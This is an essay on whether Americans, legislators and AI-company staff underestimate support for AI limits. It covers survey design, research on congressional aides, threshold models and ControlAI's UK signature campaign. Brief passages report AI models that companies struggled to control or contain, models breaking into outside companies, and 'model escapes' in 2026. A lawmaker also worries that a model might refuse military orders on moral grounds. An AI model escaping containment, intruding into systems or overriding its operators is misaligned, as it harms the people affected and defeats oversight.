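Sparkman and colleagues found that Americans greatly underestimate support for climate policies, and the same is true of proposals to protect future generations. Limits on AI are similar in that large majorities tell pollsters they support them, Congress has not passed them, and few voters treat them as a priority. Americans therefore most likely underestimate support for AI limits too, but no one knows by how much. News organisations have often reported AI polls in 2026, and some voters will have noticed, which could make the underestimate smaller.

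If people underestimate support for AI safety tests, *homophily*, the tendency to associate with similar people, is unlikely to be the main cause. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) points out that opponents of a policy who mostly know other opponents will underestimate support for it, while supporters who mostly know other supporters will overestimate it. Supporters of AI safety tests outnumber opponents in both parties, so homophily alone should make the average guess too high. Likelier causes of an underestimate are media coverage that gives opponents too much attention, silence among supporters, or a tendency to guess near 50% when unsure.

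### A survey that would settle it

*Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support* (Fiore Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025), a psychology study about future generations, used the same description of each proposal to measure people's own support and their guesses about others' support. A survey on AI could start from this approach and add incentives and comparisons by party.

1. Choose one limit and word it precisely. For example: "Congress should forbid companies to release their most powerful AI models until government experts have tested them for dangerous abilities." With a vague phrase such as "regulating AI", people might support one policy and guess about another.
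2. Draw a probability sample with at least 700 Democrats and 700 Republicans.
3. Ask a random half of the sample for their own opinion first and the other half for their guesses first, because people who have just stated an opinion may base their guesses on it.
4. Ask everyone what percentage of all adults, of Democrats and of Republicans will say yes to that exact question in the same survey.
5. Ask how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that more than half of each party will say yes.
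6. Pay people for accuracy.
7. Repeat the guesses for an unpopular limit on AI and for a popular policy that has nothing to do with AI.

The fifth question tests for pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. It asks for a probability, as Carlson and Hill did, so that a confident mistake doesn't look like a guess. One suitable payment, in dollars, is 1 − (*x* − *p*)². Here *p* is the probability that the respondent states, and *x* is 1 if a majority does say yes and 0 if it doesn't. If she really believes that the probability is *q*, her expected payment is

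*q*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *q*)[1 − *p*²]

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so a respondent's expected payment is highest when she states what she believes. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that most Republicans favor tests, she can expect 76 cents for saying 40% and 60 cents for saying 80%. Payment also gives people a reason to look up the answer, so the survey should use wording that no pollster has published and limit the time for each guess.

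With 700 respondents from a party and true support of about 72%, the margin of error on measured support is 3.3 points if the sample behaves like a simple random one. If individual guesses typically differ from their average by 20 points, the margin on the average guess is 1.5 points. The margin on the difference between measured support and the average guess is then about 3.6 points. Weighting would increase it, but the survey would still easily detect an underestimate of 10 points.

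The unpopular limit would help show whether uncertain people shift their guesses towards 50% or, because they assume that most political proposals are unpopular, towards a lower figure such as 27%. The table applies Landy and colleagues' formula for guesses about percentages to two results from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, giving the true percentage a weight of 0.25.

| Policy | Actual support | Expected guess if people shade towards 50% | Expected guess if they shade towards 27% |
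|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 56% | 37% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than guardrails | 21% | 42% | 25% |

If the average guess of support for safety tests were about 56%, most supporters would probably know they were in the majority, and publicising the true figure would change little. If it were 37%, many would think they were outnumbered. Guesses about the policy unrelated to AI would then show whether the mistake was particular to AI. The first column of guesses might also show that people think a ban has twice as much support as it really has when guardrails are the alternative. Correcting them would then weaken the campaign for a ban.

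The survey should also ask people how strongly they hold their opinion and how many others they think hold it strongly, because respondents may set a higher bar for "support" than the pollster does.

### How a congressional office learns what voters want

Members of Congress depend heavily on their staff to tell them what constituents think. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes studied the chiefs of staff and legislative directors who use that information to advise members on how to vote. More than 80% of these aides called constituents' opinions or messages extremely or very important to their advice. But House offices can't afford regular representative polls of their districts, so aides rely on cheaper signs of public opinion.

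In follow-up interviews, 18 aides described a process that varied little between offices. Staff log phone calls, emails, letters and faxes in a database, sort them by issue and count how many people take each side. They often include the count in their advice on a bill, and at weekly meetings they review which issues constituents have raised most. Some offices also draw on town halls, private meetings, comments on social media or the member's own door-to-door canvassing.

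A count of letters measures how many people cared enough to write. If 70% of a district wants mandatory tests for advanced AI but nobody writes about it, the count will show no interest. If a company then asks its employees to write against a testing bill, the count will show opposition. Few voters put AI among their top issues, so offices probably hear from an unrepresentative minority.

### How wrong the aides were

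In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked senior aides what percentage of people in their member's district or state would agree with each of five policies. They received answers from 101 aides in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. They estimated actual opinion in each place using statistical models based mainly on a national survey of about 50,000 people.

| Policy | Actual support across districts and states | Aides' errors |
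|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73–95% | 91% of aides guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide emissions | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act (Obama's health law) | 39–69% | All Democratic aides guessed too low, and nearly all Republicans too high |
| Infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low, and Democrats also tended to |
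| A higher minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low, and Democrats also tended to |

Some of this underestimation reflects the usual tendency to guess too close to 50%, since four of the five policies had majority support almost everywhere. That tendency can't explain the largest errors, because with the settings in the first column of guesses above, it turns a true 85% into 61%, an error of only 24 points. On background checks, Republican aides in safe seats were more likely to underestimate support than those in close races, but even aides who expected their member to win by only 2 points were off by an estimated 43 points. On the other policies, aides in close races were generally no more accurate than those in safe seats. Aides with long experience in Congress weren't more accurate either.

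Aides also projected their own opinions onto constituents. Aides who supported a policy estimated its support among constituents at 17 to 36 points higher than aides who opposed it, depending on the policy. This is clearest for the health law, because actual opinion was fairly evenly divided and each party's aides erred toward their own side.

Contact with interest groups may also contribute to these errors. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups were less accurate. But business groups in the study mostly took conservative positions and citizens' groups liberal ones, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could not tell whether money or ideology was responsible. They tried to isolate the influence of donors with a list experiment, a method for asking about something embarrassing. Half the aides said how many of four kinds of people had given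 them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half did the same with a list that also included "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member".

The average count was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor. This estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.27 and a 95% range from slightly below zero to nearly all aides. Aides could also gain a new perspective from a donor without misjudging their constituents. A second experiment addressed that link more directly and found that aides were more likely to treat letters from businesses as representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary constituents.

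### State politicians, and objections to the research

David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found a similar pattern among people who run for office themselves. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (2018), they surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014 about opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. This difference held among politicians from the same district, so it was not just that Republicans ran in more conservative places. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear disproportionately from conservatives, who had become especially likely to contact them.

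Later work supports the main finding in some settings but not in others. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and most of them also overestimated how conservative voters were. In *The People Think What I Think* (2024), Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira studied American lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and other unelected elites. They found that these elites were about as inaccurate, but in no single political direction, because they assumed that the public agreed with them. Pereira's study of Swedish members of parliament, *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, attributes their errors both to meeting some kinds of voters more than others and to projecting their own preferences onto the rest.

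A more basic objection is that polls may be the wrong standard for judging aides' guesses. In November 2016, three months after the survey of congressional aides, Maine and Nevada held referendums on extending background checks for gun sales. Maine rejected the proposal with 48% in favour, and Nevada passed it by less than one percentage point. Yet the estimates based on polls put support for background checks at 73% or more in every district and state. An aide in either state who guessed 50% would have been far below the poll-based estimate but close to the share who voted for a detailed proposal after a campaign.

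The same could happen with AI. A legislator who doubts that 72% of her party's voters would still support mandatory safety tests after months of advertisements about China may be predicting the outcome of a campaign rather than misreading current opinion. To find out, researchers would have to ask her to estimate support both now and after such a campaign. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues checked two simpler versions of the objection. All the aides they interviewed had taken the question to cover every resident, not just the member's supporters, and the preferences of likely voters differed little from those of all citizens.

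No one seems to have asked legislators or aides to guess how many voters support limits on AI, and earlier research doesn't clearly predict how they would answer. Regulating companies is traditionally a liberal cause, so officials who overestimate how conservative voters are would guess too low. Frequent contact with AI companies that oppose strict rules would also lower their guesses, though the industry is divided. But many aides want AI regulation themselves, which could raise their guesses if they assume voters share their views.

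### What officials say about AI

Large majorities of congressional aides in both parties want the government to regulate AI when they answer confidentially. *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a series on HillFaith, a Christian website for congressional staff, reports a survey by a service called CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 96% of aides to Democrats and 77% of aides to Republicans said that the government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI. The published total of 86% is the average of the two parties' figures.

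Aides also disagreed with the president about state laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (February 2026) reports that 57% of aides surveyed preferred a combination of federal and state rules, while 37% wanted federal rules only. The combination was preferred by 57.5% of Republican aides and 57% of Democratic ones. Trump was then trying to override state AI laws, so most of these Republican aides privately rejected his position. HillFaith gives no sample size, and aides who choose to answer such surveys may be unusual. Neither question was about a limit on the most capable models.

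The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that respondents named AI far more often than any other area as the one most in need of additional federal regulation. In 2026, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier and level with experts and web searches. Some policymakers may therefore use AI to learn what voters think about it.

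Some members of Congress have begun to compare their worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a low-profile House subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026 where members ended up airing different fears. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Members could learn from the meeting that the other party was also uneasy, but not whether it would vote for any particular limit. McGuire's concern might even lead him to oppose restrictions that other members want.

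Officials can know that their colleagues support a bill and still expect it to fail, because popular bills often fail for lack of time or because leaders won't schedule a vote. In a survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, only 13% of respondents on Capitol Hill expected Congress to pass AI regulation in 2024, and it did not. Such pessimism doesn't show that respondents misjudged their colleagues' opinions, but it can discourage an aide from spending weeks on a bill.

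Opinion among officials can also change faster than their colleagues notice. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| Share who said AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% |
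| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

If about 200 Republicans answered each time, the margin of error on their 25-point rise is about 9 points, so chance can't explain it. A Republican mayor who correctly believed in 2022 that most of her party's officials did not favour regulation would have been wrong to believe it a year later. These figures are now dated, and the question covered all of AI. Hatz and colleagues also found that 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt well enough informed. Officials unsure of their own judgement may be especially likely to wait for others to speak first.

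### Smoke in the room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people may fail to respond to such dangers because everyone else looks calm. His main example was an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke slowly entered the room.

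| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students who did not know about the experiment | 38% of groups |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

A lone student had a 25% chance of not reporting the smoke. If students in groups of three had each acted the same way, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky argues that groups reported it less often than this because nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and so sees only people who appear calm. He thinks a fire alarm ends this by making it socially acceptable to leave. He thought that no event would do the same for advanced AI before it was too late.

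The experiment fits only part of that account. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had not thought it was a fire, and some had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. If they were telling the truth, the others' calm had changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to show. A researcher at an AI company may likewise be sincerely unworried, partly because her colleagues seem to be. An anonymous survey would then record her as unworried, because she would not be hiding any alarm.

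Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputed the need for an alarm in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), arguing that groups can escape this kind of paralysis more gradually, without one decisive signal. Events in 2026 give both views some support. AI models broke into outside companies, which many people might once have expected to serve as an alarm, but prominent figures drew opposite lessons from the break-ins. Still, some researchers and engineers spoke publicly in favor of a ban that autumn.

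### What employees of AI companies know about one another

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many staff at the two companies had stopped believing that the most powerful unreleased models could safely go to the public. Those models are far ahead of the ones on sale, and both companies had trouble controlling or containing them in internal tests. Some employees thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might delay its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company.

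This doesn't look much like pluralistic ignorance. Axios gave no figure for how many share the doubts, so the doubters may not be a majority. Staff were also arguing with one another about whether to keep future models for internal use, so they are unlikely to think they are alone. Colleagues at an AI company talk every day and can read the same test results, unlike the students in the smoke experiment, who were strangers sitting in silence.

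Reluctance to speak outside the company seems a better explanation. An employee who goes public may lose her job, her shares and her access to the work, and she may owe the company confidentiality. She may also believe that stopping at her company would achieve nothing while its rivals carried on. Either concern could keep her quiet even if she knew that all her colleagues agreed with her.

Some ignorance of others' views could remain between companies, or between junior staff and executives. An engineer at OpenAI may know her own team's views but have little idea how many people at Google DeepMind share them. An outside body could test this by anonymously asking employees of several companies what they think, what they guess colleagues at their own company and at others think, and what they would be willing to say publicly. If employees guessed accurately but still kept quiet in public,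 that would suggest they are reluctant to speak. If they greatly underestimated how many colleagues agree with them, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance, and publishing the results might be enough to make them speak.

AI experts and the public agree about regulation more than either group might expect. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM reports that Pew researchers surveyed 1,013 experts who had written or presented work for AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Of these experts, 56% worried more that the United States would regulate AI too little than too much, as did 58% of the public. The two groups disagree about many other AI issues, and a guest on a podcast with Wiblin described people being surprised by how far apart they were. Insiders who have heard about those disagreements could easily assume that the groups also disagree about regulation, and so could voters who see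 experts mainly as people who build AI.

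## How hidden agreement becomes visible, and what follows when it does

If voters and AI experts wrongly assume that they disagree about regulation, publishing the true figures may help surprisingly little. For example, a Republican senator who reads a poll learns that most Republican voters want safety tests, but not whether her colleagues have read it too or would stand by her if she said so in public.

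### Common knowledge and public events

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe used this idea in his 2001 book *Rational Ritual* to explain why people hold ceremonies and rallies, and why companies pay so much to advertise during them.

Two senators might both favour a licensing law, but each be willing to say so only if the other will. An aide privately tells each that the other is in favour. The first senator now knows what the second thinks, but she doesn't know whether he has been told her view. If he hasn't, he will stay quiet, and she will be alone if she speaks. Another private message could reassure her, but then he wouldn't know whether she had received it. A public hearing where they hear each other speak removes all these doubts at once, because each can see the other listening.

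Chwe's best-known commercial example is the Macintosh, which Apple advertised during the 1984 Super Bowl. A computer that few people own attracts little software, so buyers wanted to know that many other potential buyers had seen the same advertisement.

In practice, people act when they are confident enough that others agree, without working through what everyone believes about everyone else's beliefs. A poll can become something like a public event, as when a candidate quotes it in a televised debate. But most AI polls reach their readers one at a time. They also describe the views of voters, whereas a legislator who fears isolation wants to know the views of other legislators.

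### Ten legislators and one changed mind

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of such situations in 1978. In it, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's example was a crowd that might riot, but the model applies equally well to speeches.

Ten legislators all privately favour a limit on advanced AI, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one legislator at each. The legislator with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken.

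If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first legislator still speaks, but no one else is willing to speak after only one person has. The other nine stay silent, including two who would speak if one more person did.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and an anonymous survey would find unanimous support in both groups. Nearly identical private opinions can therefore produce either silence or a wave of open support. Someone who watched the second group would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it had one lone supporter and nine opponents.

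The stalled group is also easy to start again. If a campaigner persuades any one of the silent nine to speak, there are two speakers, both people with a threshold of 2 join them, and the rest follow. So campaigners have reason to value one early signature far more than its share of the total.

Real thresholds are neither fixed nor known, and people who never agreed can also join once a position is gaining support. Ted Cruz, for example, voted against the moratorium he had championed, and some of the other 98 senators who voted to remove it may also have joined the winning side. Sudden unity is therefore weak evidence of how much people agreed beforehand.

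### A model of strict and loose cultures

Granovetter's model holds private opinions constant. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) lets opinions, actions and beliefs about others all change together. It also compares "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish dissent, with "loose" ones, which tolerate it.

A person in the model can speak for a new norm (*x* = 1), speak against it (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0). She chooses whichever gives the highest value of

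*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*zx*

Here *b* is the benefit of backing the new norm, and *c* is what she loses by speaking at all. Her own attitude is *y* and her belief about the average attitude is *z*, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how much she minds contradicting herself and contradicting others, respectively. Her score for staying silent is always zero.

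For example, a legislator might favour a limit (*y* = 0.5) but think her colleagues oppose it (*z* = −0.5), with *b* and *c* both at 0.2. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Score for speaking in favour | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Loose culture (*k*₁ = 0.6, *k*₂ = 0.3) | 0.15 | Speaks in favour |
| Strict culture (*k*₁ = 0.3, *k*₂ = 0.6) | −0.15 | Stays silent |
| Strict culture, but speaking costs nothing | 0.05 | Speaks in favour |
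| Strict culture, but she learns that colleagues agree (*z* = 0.5) | 0.45 | Speaks in favour |

After each round, people revise their beliefs partly by watching others. They see only the average position of those who spoke. If 1% of a group speaks for a limit, 4% speak against it and 95% say nothing, the visible average is −0.6, even if everyone who kept quiet is in favour.

Gavrilets and colleagues find that people can misjudge what others think even when nobody hides their views. Attitudes change first and beliefs about others' attitudes catch up later, so the gap between them grows and then closes. The gap peaks early and high in loose cultures, then fades, while in strict ones it builds slowly and lasts. The researchers say loose cultures respond best to messages about the benefits of change, backed by accurate polls. In strict cultures they would first make it safer to speak, through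 anonymity or legal protection.

In the example above, correcting the legislator's belief raised her score more than removing the cost did. The recommendation for strict cultures makes sense only because the model assumes that people there are slow to revise their beliefs. The model doesn't address whether one well-publicised figure could overcome that slowness.

The model is not based on data, and its time steps have no fixed length. The researchers estimate that 500 steps could represent 50 to 100 days for an everyday habit such as recycling, but 10 to 40 years for a subject that people encounter only weekly or monthly. They suggest that the model may explain why Geiger and colleagues found somewhat more misjudgement about climate action in looser countries, since the surveys may have been taken when misjudgement there was near its peak. But the model could probably also have explained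 the opposite result if the surveys had been taken at another time.

The model is more useful for showing that a single survey of people's guesses about others' views on AI would be hard to interpret, because a large gap between those guesses and actual opinion might be growing or about to close. It also suggests that a political party can punish dissent more than the country around it does. For example, a Republican member of Congress who criticises the president's AI policy may face a primary challenge, while an American voter who does the same risks little.

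### Signatures first, publication later

AI campaigners have tried to get round the problem of who speaks first, for instance by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together. Organisers circulated the Statement on Superintelligence in confidence before its release in October 2025. It was published with the signatures of Bannon, Rice and the Nobel laureates already on it, so none of them had to be the only public supporter while the others decided.

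The text has to suit everyone who signs, so it tends to be short and general. Some organisers write a sentence and then look for people to sign it. Others first ask the people they most want as signatories what they would sign, which takes longer but should produce fewer refusals. Some AI safety researchers who agreed with the substance of a later statement calling for a ban still declined to sign because of an ambiguous term, a missing condition or a dislike of attention. Readers of a published list can see how many people signed, but not how many people were asked or why some declined.

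A conditional pledge goes further by letting signatories agree to be named only if a certain number of others are. AI campaigners have suggested this option to hesitant researchers. In the stalled group of ten legislators, where speaking in turn stopped after one, an organiser could collect all ten conditions in confidence and look for the largest group whose conditions are all met. That group would include all ten, because even the most cautious member required only nine others.

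The method depends on the organiser's discretion and on people saying truthfully how many others they need to join them. It also fails if there is too little support to meet their conditions. The organiser then learns that support is lacking, which is discouraging, but nobody has been exposed.

### Briefing British legislators one by one

The most thorough attempt to build common knowledge about AI among legislators is in Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, began briefing members of parliament in late 2024 and asked each to support a public statement. The group's *Superintelligent AI* page calls common knowledge of the threat "essential". A comment published with Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, describes the aim as people knowing that others know about the risk.

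Much of the work is teaching. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. She showed them the signatories of a one-sentence warning about extinction from 2023, who included AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. She also brought a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that systems were safe before release. ControlAI was helping many of these legislators form an opinion rather than reveal one they already held, so its success is only partly evidence about pluralistic ignorance.

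The public signature is the part that resembles the threshold model, since each new name makes the next less conspicuous. Staffers and MPs had warned at the start that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about 1 in 3 of the legislators briefed had signed. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the figure was about 1 in 2 a year later. The rise is consistent with signatures encouraging more signatures, but more practised staff and a year of alarming news about AI could also have produced it, and there is no comparison group.

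The number of legislators supporting ControlAI's campaign passed 100 by February 2026 and reached 125 by 5 May, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI doesn't publish a count by party, but matching the names on its *Campaign Statement* in about May 2026 to the parties that MPs represented at the 2024 election identifies 44 MPs.

| Party | MPs on the list | MPs elected in 2024 | Share on the list |
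|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |

The other two belong to small Northern Irish parties, and none of the five Reform UK members elected in 2024 is on the list. The campaign is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but its supporters in the Commons lean clearly to the left. Conservative support is stronger in the House of Lords, where signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Signing is less politically risky for members of the Lords because they never face voters.

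García Martínez's follow-up, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, says that party made little difference to how the meetings went and a legislator's background mattered more. This is consistent with a party gap in signatures if Conservative MPs were as friendly as other legislators in the meetings but less willing to sign, or if fewer of them agreed to meet.

The statement is also milder than ControlAI's own aims. It says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security but asks only that the government keep a promise to regulate the most powerful AI. A Labour MP could sign it without opposing her party's stated policy.

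### From signatures to a bill

Signatories have since taken stronger steps. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, 11 MPs from three parties proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* that by July the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading a push through ControlAI for politicians to treat AI as such a threat.

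On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law News (*Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

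Fewer people signed the letter than the 93 people at Westminster who had backed the milder statement by May. Some supporters of regulation probably don't support a ban, like many American voters, though others may not have been asked to sign in time.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Bills of this kind rarely become law because backbenchers control little parliamentary time.

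ControlAI has made agreement visible among backbenchers but has not changed the positions of ministers, who hear mostly from other groups. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

The same assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for how quickly it recruited parliamentarians. Its authors disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. The ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, nearly twice as many as ControlAI had after 16. The People's Pledge had a familiar cause and a sympathetic press, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a subject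 that most legislators had never considered.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, is a more demanding comparison. It got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law, and the Climate Change Act passed in November 2008. About 200,000 people had written to their MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent roughly 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits those emails with 5 to 10 signatures.

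### What happens when people learn the true figure

The best-known successful correction comes from Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed. The researchers told half of them, chosen at random, the real figure, then let all the men choose between a gift card and signing their wives up to a job-matching service.

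About 32% of the men who had learned the figure chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small enough that it could be due to chance.

In Riyadh, fear of disapproval held the husbands back, and once it eased, each could act without the others. A senator who learns that her party's voters want safety tests has one less reason to stay silent, but she still can't pass a law alone.

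Results on climate change are weaker. In a study of about 8,000 people, Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) corrected Americans' beliefs about their fellow citizens and found that they became more willing to donate and to support climate policies, especially if they had been sceptical. Geiger and colleagues tried a similar correction in 11 countries and found almost no effect, except that people may have become slightly more willing to voice support for climate action (by about 0.05 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that included zero). Most people in those countries had already guessed that they were in the majority, so there was little to correct.

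*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) was a still larger test. It tried 11 kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries, including one that corrected what people thought their compatriots believed. None made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Fiore Law and colleagues' correction about future generations changed opinion only modestly.

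Legislators may be harder to reach than volunteers in a survey. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent a randomly chosen half of New Mexico's state representatives the results of a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal. Those representatives voted more in line with their constituents than the others did. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators a free guide to opinion in their districts, only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents wanted. The New Mexico poll concerned a single upcoming vote. If that explains the difference, a district poll on mandatory AI tests would have the most influence in the week before a vote.

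Nobody seems to have run an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about how many others support limits on advanced AI. The climate results suggest that such a correction would achieve little where supporters already know they are the majority.

### Whether publicity can backfire

Visible agreement can also help opponents of limits organise. The AI industry and its investors have funded political committees, and *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* cites up to $200 million across two of them before the 2026 midterms. Public campaigns for limits may have encouraged this spending, but the companies also had commercial reasons to spend the money anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the campaigns caused it. Gavrilets and colleagues think that the early stages of a change are especially vulnerable to backlash because supporters still feel isolated.

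A second danger is that the first people to speak can make the issue seem to belong to their party. Suppose that, of the ten legislators, the five with even thresholds are Democrats and the five with odd thresholds are Republicans, and that each counts only speakers from their own party. The first Democrat speaks. The next needs two Democrats and sees one, while the most willing Republican needs one Republican and sees none. Only one legislator speaks instead of ten, though nobody's threshold has changed. Conditional pledges wouldn't help either. Five of the ten need at least five others to join them, but each has only four colleagues in their own party. Without those five, the other conditional pledges fail in turn, leaving only the first speaker, who doesn't need anyone else to join.

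A long list of progressive names might likewise do nothing to make Republicans speak. Depending on one party is risky even when that party is friendly. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group, had more than 130 supporters among MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) object instead that warnings about extinction don't move the public. They found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

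They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They advise campaigning on jobs, relationships and children, and letting concern about those subjects create demand for regulation.

Search volume is a crude measure, though, because a voter can support safety tests or become more worried about AI without searching for "AI regulation". In the polls the paper cites, concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%, so the warnings had not put people off either. The paper also predates the model escapes of 2026, which gave the public a concrete case. Several of its authors work in campaign communications, a field that benefits from the conclusion that campaigns need better messages.

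Campaigners who prefer blunt warnings reply that when experts who fear extinction say nothing, the public takes their silence as evidence that the fear is a fringe view, while companies go on lobbying. They add that people will respond sensibly to a crisis only if they already understand the danger. García Martínez also argues against changing the message to suit the listener, because legislators must be able to repeat the argument to colleagues and constituents, and will lose trust in a campaigner who says different things to different parties.

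The signatures ControlAI collected are good evidence for part of this reply. More than 100 politicians signed a statement about extinction after insiders had predicted that none would. But they signed after a briefing of up to 45 minutes in which they could ask questions, and a voter scrolling past a headline gets no such briefing. The blunt message may therefore work on legislators in a meeting but fail on the public in an advertisement. A campaign that wins over legislators this way still has to persuade them that their voters care enough about AI to reward them for acting.

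## How far support for limits counts in elections and legislation

Legislators considering limits on AI need to know the breadth of support (how many voters agree with them), its intensity (how strongly those voters hold that opinion), and its salience (how much the issue matters to them compared with others, especially when they vote). Support for limits on advanced AI is broad, and people with strong feelings about AI are mostly against it, but very few voters chose a candidate in 2026 because of the issue.

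A minority can outweigh a large majority if its members are more likely to change their vote over the issue. Suppose 70% of a district wants mandatory safety tests and 30% opposes them, but only 2% of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, compared with 10% of the opponents. A legislator who backs the tests could gain at most 1.4% of the electorate (2% of 70%) and could lose 3% (10% of 30%).

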